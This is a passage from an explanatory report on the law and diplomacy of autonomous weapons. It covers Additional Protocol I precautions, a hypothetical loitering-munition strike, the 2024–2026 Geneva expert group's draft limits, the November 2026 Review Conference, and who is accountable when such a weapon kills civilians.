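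## The Geneva talks: limits on force as international law

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense. In Geneva, diplomats have spent twelve years discussing rules for every party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocols of this 1980 treaty restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether a judgement made at launch about civilian harm can cover force that software chooses later.

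### Duties before and during an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must not launch a disproportionate attack. The duty to minimise harm applies even when the attack is proportionate, so a commander may break the law by using a large warhead when they could easily have achieved the same result with a smaller one.

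After launch, the attacker must still cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article doesn't specify who has to notice. On a literal reading, the duty never arises if nobody is watching, so an army could avoid it by buying weapons without cameras or radios. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A commander who has a drone with a working abort function should need a good reason to use a drone without one. Still, the article doesn't prohibit weapons that nobody can recall, such as the artillery shells that armies fire every day.

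It is also unclear what counts as one attack. If the four drones in the valley make one attack, the commander can weigh the total harm against the total advantage, and a valuable strike can make up for a pointless one. If each strike is a separate attack, each has to be proportionate by itself. The protocol forbids attackers to treat clearly separate targets in a town or village as one target, but that rule doesn't cover open farmland.

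Neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined the protocol, although the United States accepts that attacks must be proportionate and that attackers must take feasible precautions.

### A weapon launched two hours before it strikes

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a loitering munition at noon to search farmland for one type of rocket launcher. Pictures from that morning show no civilians near the tracks where the launchers hide. Her legal adviser thinks up to two expected civilian deaths wouldn't be excessive if the strike destroyed a launcher. At two o'clock the weapon finds a launcher in a farmyard, where a family of six has just stopped to rest.

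In *"Out of the Loop"*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two American specialists in military law, argue that a commander who knows the weapon's limits can judge proportionality in advance. The legal test is what she could reasonably expect, not what happens, and people can decide before launch how much civilian harm to allow for each type of target. On this view, the strike at two o'clock can be lawful even if all six people die.

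The commander's estimate at noon has to include the chance that somebody will arrive. Suppose a group of six stops beside a launcher once every ten hours on average, and a strike would kill them all. The chance of at least one such stop is 18% in two hours but less than 2% in ten minutes. If the commander counts every such stop as six deaths, the expected toll is about 1.1 for the two-hour flight and 0.1 for the ten-minute one. Both are below the adviser's limit of two, so both launches would be allowed, even though nobody who saw the farmyard at two o'clock would approve the strike.

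If a surveillance drone shows the family at ten to two and the link works, the commander has to stop the attack. If the link is down, she can't, and the legal question is whether it was reasonable at noon to release a weapon that would operate for two hours and that she might be unable to recall. Delay alone doesn't make a launch unlawful. A Tomahawk cruise missile takes almost two hours to fly 1,600 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour, but the people who launch it usually know which building it will hit and can study the surroundings beforehand.

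The ICRC requires a person to assess the particular context, and under its position paper the commander should be satisfied about every strike that could occur. At noon she knows the district but not the farmyard, so she would probably have to change the plan. She could cut the search to ten minutes, restrict it to a wood with no houses, or keep the area under observation over a working link. The ICRC would also prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That ban might not cover this weapon if it recognises launchers reliably, because the uncertainty is mostly about the farmyard.

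Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the required control depends on the weapon and how an army uses it. They want people to catch the machine's errors and remain accountable, and they want decisions about life left to beings capable of moral judgement. By default, a person would choose the target, perhaps from several that the software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles, where a person might only be able to veto an attack. The weapon launched at noon is offensive, roams for two hours and flies over farms, so somebody would have to choose the launcher as the target at two o'clock, and would probably see the family. If jamming had cut the link by then, the weapon couldn't attack.

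That approach protects the family best but puts the army at the greatest disadvantage when an enemy can jam the link. It also requires states to agree on which uses deserve an exception. Schmitt and Thurnher stay closest to the wording of Article 57, but their answer depends on how accurately the commander can estimate who might arrive, and few staffs have reliable figures for that. The ICRC seems to give commanders the best guidance, because it explains what to change when they can't make that estimate.

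The British campaign group Article 36 brought "meaningful human control", the standard in Amoroso and Tamburrini's title, into the debate in 2013. No treaty in force uses the phrase to regulate weapons. Because there is no agreed test for the standard, a government can accept it and still hold that setting a boundary and a time limit at noon is enough control.

### The limits in the expert group's drafts

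The expert group on autonomous weapons met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Its mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contains several clauses that affect how much force a weapon can use:

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Effect on the level of force | After link loss |
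|---|---|---|
| No use if the effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Can rule out an attack, but sets no quantity | Works, because people decide before launch |
| Limit the types of target | Narrows what the weapon may strike | Works as well as the recognition software |
| Limit the duration | Leaves less time for attacks and for the scene to change | Works with a clock on board |
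| Limit the area, with a defined perimeter | Keeps attacks out of places the user has excluded | Works unless the weapon misjudges its position |
| Limit the number of engagements | Caps the number of attacks | Works, though separate drones need separate caps |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Stops the weapon from loosening its own limits | Works if the software enforces it |
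| A person assesses the legal obligations | Can lead to any of the other limits | Only assessments made before the loss still help |
| Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Ends the attack | A built-in mechanism works; an operator's command doesn't |

The draft explicitly covers only two of the five parts of the level of force. It limits the number of engagements and provides for stopping, but has no separate limit on the warhead, the aim point or the munitions used against each target. It also doesn't define an engagement, so if an aircraft fires four missiles at one truck, that might count as one engagement or four. The general requirement that people can anticipate and control the weapon's effects might fill these gaps, but it doesn't give engineers a specific limit to design to.

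The limits on duration and area have no figures either. A state could allow a weapon to search 5,000 square kilometres for two days and argue that it had set a limit. It would still have to show that the effects were "adequately" anticipated and controlled, and other states would probably dispute that. A protocol could set different maximum durations and areas for different uses, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose different levels of human control for different uses.

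The deactivation clause offers less protection than it seems. It joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no radio would comply. The timer would stop the weapon from circling all night, but nobody could call off its dive on the farmyard. Even for a weapon with a radio, the word "timely" leaves unclear whether deactivating it four seconds before impact is early enough.

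The clause on mission parameters originally barred only "significant" changes. That might have allowed a weapon to extend its search by a minute, or to accept a slightly poorer match with its target profile. By September the draft was stricter. In a statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch described a provision allowing only a human to change the target and mission parameters.

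The December draft prohibits the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, but says only that states "should" restrict duration, area and engagements. A commander could therefore exceed a recommended limit without breaking any rule, as long as the attack complied with existing law. The group had given similar advice in 2023, when it concluded that states should limit target types, duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

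The definition of the weapons these clauses cover is broad. In a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, in den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. It therefore covers a loitering munition sold with both an operator mode and an autonomous mode. Under the US directive, by contrast, a weapon's classification depends partly on its intended use.

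### What changed on the last night

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report from 7 July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before the talks were due to end. On the last evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late while formally meeting its deadline. The report's official date is therefore 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

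The Washington Post later reported that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten much of the text that day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Post's finding that they forced out a requirement for humans to review AI-selected targets. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary of the Post's article by China's Xinhua news agency, says the changes came in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers gone. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the edits.

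According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report also dropped references to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its scope narrowed from all international law to the law of war.

The most important deletions for the level of force are probably those of predictability and human review of targets. The July draft had required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, which engineers can test before anyone uses the weapon. The prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate partly replaces this requirement, because a commander can't anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. But the prohibition applies to a particular use of the weapon, after the army has bought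 it.

The limits on targets, time, area and number probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch doesn't list them among the deletions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, records that in den Bosch told diplomats the report still specifies how people exercise control.

The chair called the requirement "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. If the report uses the chair's wording, a government could argue that an automatic rule in the software counts as control, as long as a person exercised judgment at some point. Human Rights Watch doesn't seem to read the phrase that way, since it summarises the final requirement as human control and judgment.

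Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate told the meeting that Türkiye doesn't read the report as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In its reading, the word "must" only restates duties that states already have. Türkiye also said the report shouldn't become a step towards a binding treaty. A state that reads the report this way could accept all of it without changing its weapons.

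### What the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations and proposed two more rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The quadcopters near Bakhmut would break this rule if they worked as their maker described.

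The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, which may use force only as a last resort under human rights law. Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning leads to a narrower rule, because a weapon aimed at soldiers could be lawful where a commander knows there are no civilians. But soldiers who surrender would still be at risk, even with no civilians present.

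The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would exclude civilian vehicles and buildings that an army is using, because their legal status can change before the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, but the July draft dropped it. The rule would have forbidden the autonomous attack on the filling station in Zaporizhzhia even if the station had been supplying an army. It wouldn't have protected the family in the farmyard, because a rocket launcher is a military objective by nature wherever it is parked.

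### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. The decision to negotiate a treaty belonged to the Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of the CCW's parties in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol.

In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (55%). Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, makes the weaker claim that the same 98 support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Neither number was enough, because the CCW decides by consensus and any party can block a decision.

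Russia argued that the existing law of war fully covers autonomous weapons. At the September meeting, its delegate expected the weapons to reduce harm in war and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria answered that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. China praised the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

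Russia is right that the law already applies, and the December draft repeats the point. The best argument for new rules is that applying the law to the farmyard case gives at least three answers, and the law doesn't settle which one a commander has to follow. The objectors' best argument is the practical one that a treaty would mostly limit countries with few autonomous weapons if the main producers refused to join.

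*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, describes the drafting almost hour by hour. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Friday evening, supporters were offering a "framework protocol", and overnight they retreated to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", though the second phrase appears almost word for word in the convention's full title. By half past three, the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

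The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any state can block that decision too. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

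Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to negotiate outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, but Russia, the United States and China have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set firm limits on time, area and engagements, but those three countries could keep using weapons that exceed the limits if they stayed out again.

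### Who answers when force exceeds intent

If the strike on the farmyard kills the family, the commander will probably not have committed a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an attacker is guilty of a disproportionate attack only if she launches it intentionally, knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. At noon the commander thought the chance that people would be there was about one in five. She may have been reckless, but the statute generally requires awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Additional Protocol I, an excessive attack is likewise a grave breach only if the attacker has such knowledge when launching it.

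If she had seen the family in a surveillance picture and left the attack running while the link still worked, the case against her would be much stronger. Military law in many countries can also punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime, for example as neglect of duty. Such punishment depends on the armed forces being willing to act, and the US military disciplined nobody after the Patriot shootdowns.

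Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty if she knew, or should have known, that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If a lieutenant deliberately sends a drone at a crowded market, the lieutenant's commander may be held responsible for ignoring the warning signs. But the doctrine applies only if a person has committed a crime, and a drone is not a person. If everyone acted in good faith and the weapon used too much force, there was no crime for the superior to prevent.

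A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they break the law of war, even if no individual intended harm. But if the commander's judgement at noon was reasonable, a court might find no violation. Few courts have the power to hear such a case. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility.

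Governments disagree about whether this is a gap in the law. In den Bosch's account, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), the argument for new rules is that the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines. People who see no gap reply that a person always decides to launch the weapon. They can add that the law has never held someone criminally responsible for every civilian death, since an ordinary bomb with a faulty fin can also kill a family without anybody committing a crime.

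Autonomy makes the problem worse by dividing knowledge among several people. In the farmyard case, the engineers knew how often the software errs, the staff chose the two hours, and the commander saw a summary of both. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be guilty, although together they knew that the attack was dangerous. The objection is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because a commander who orders drones to destroy everything in a market has the same intent as one who orders soldiers to do it.

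The December draft states that people can't transfer responsibility to machines. It would oblige states to ensure individual accountability and investigate possible violations, but it would create no new crime. Firm limits on force could strengthen accountability. If a protocol allowed at most thirty minutes between launch and strike over farmland, investigators could establish a breach by showing that the commander had set a limit of two hours, without proving what she foresaw. A court would still need proof of intent or knowledge to convict her of a war crime, but the breach could support disciplinary action against her and a claim for compensation against her state.

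Investigators would also need the weapon's records, but traceability, which would have helped to preserve them, was among the references removed in September.
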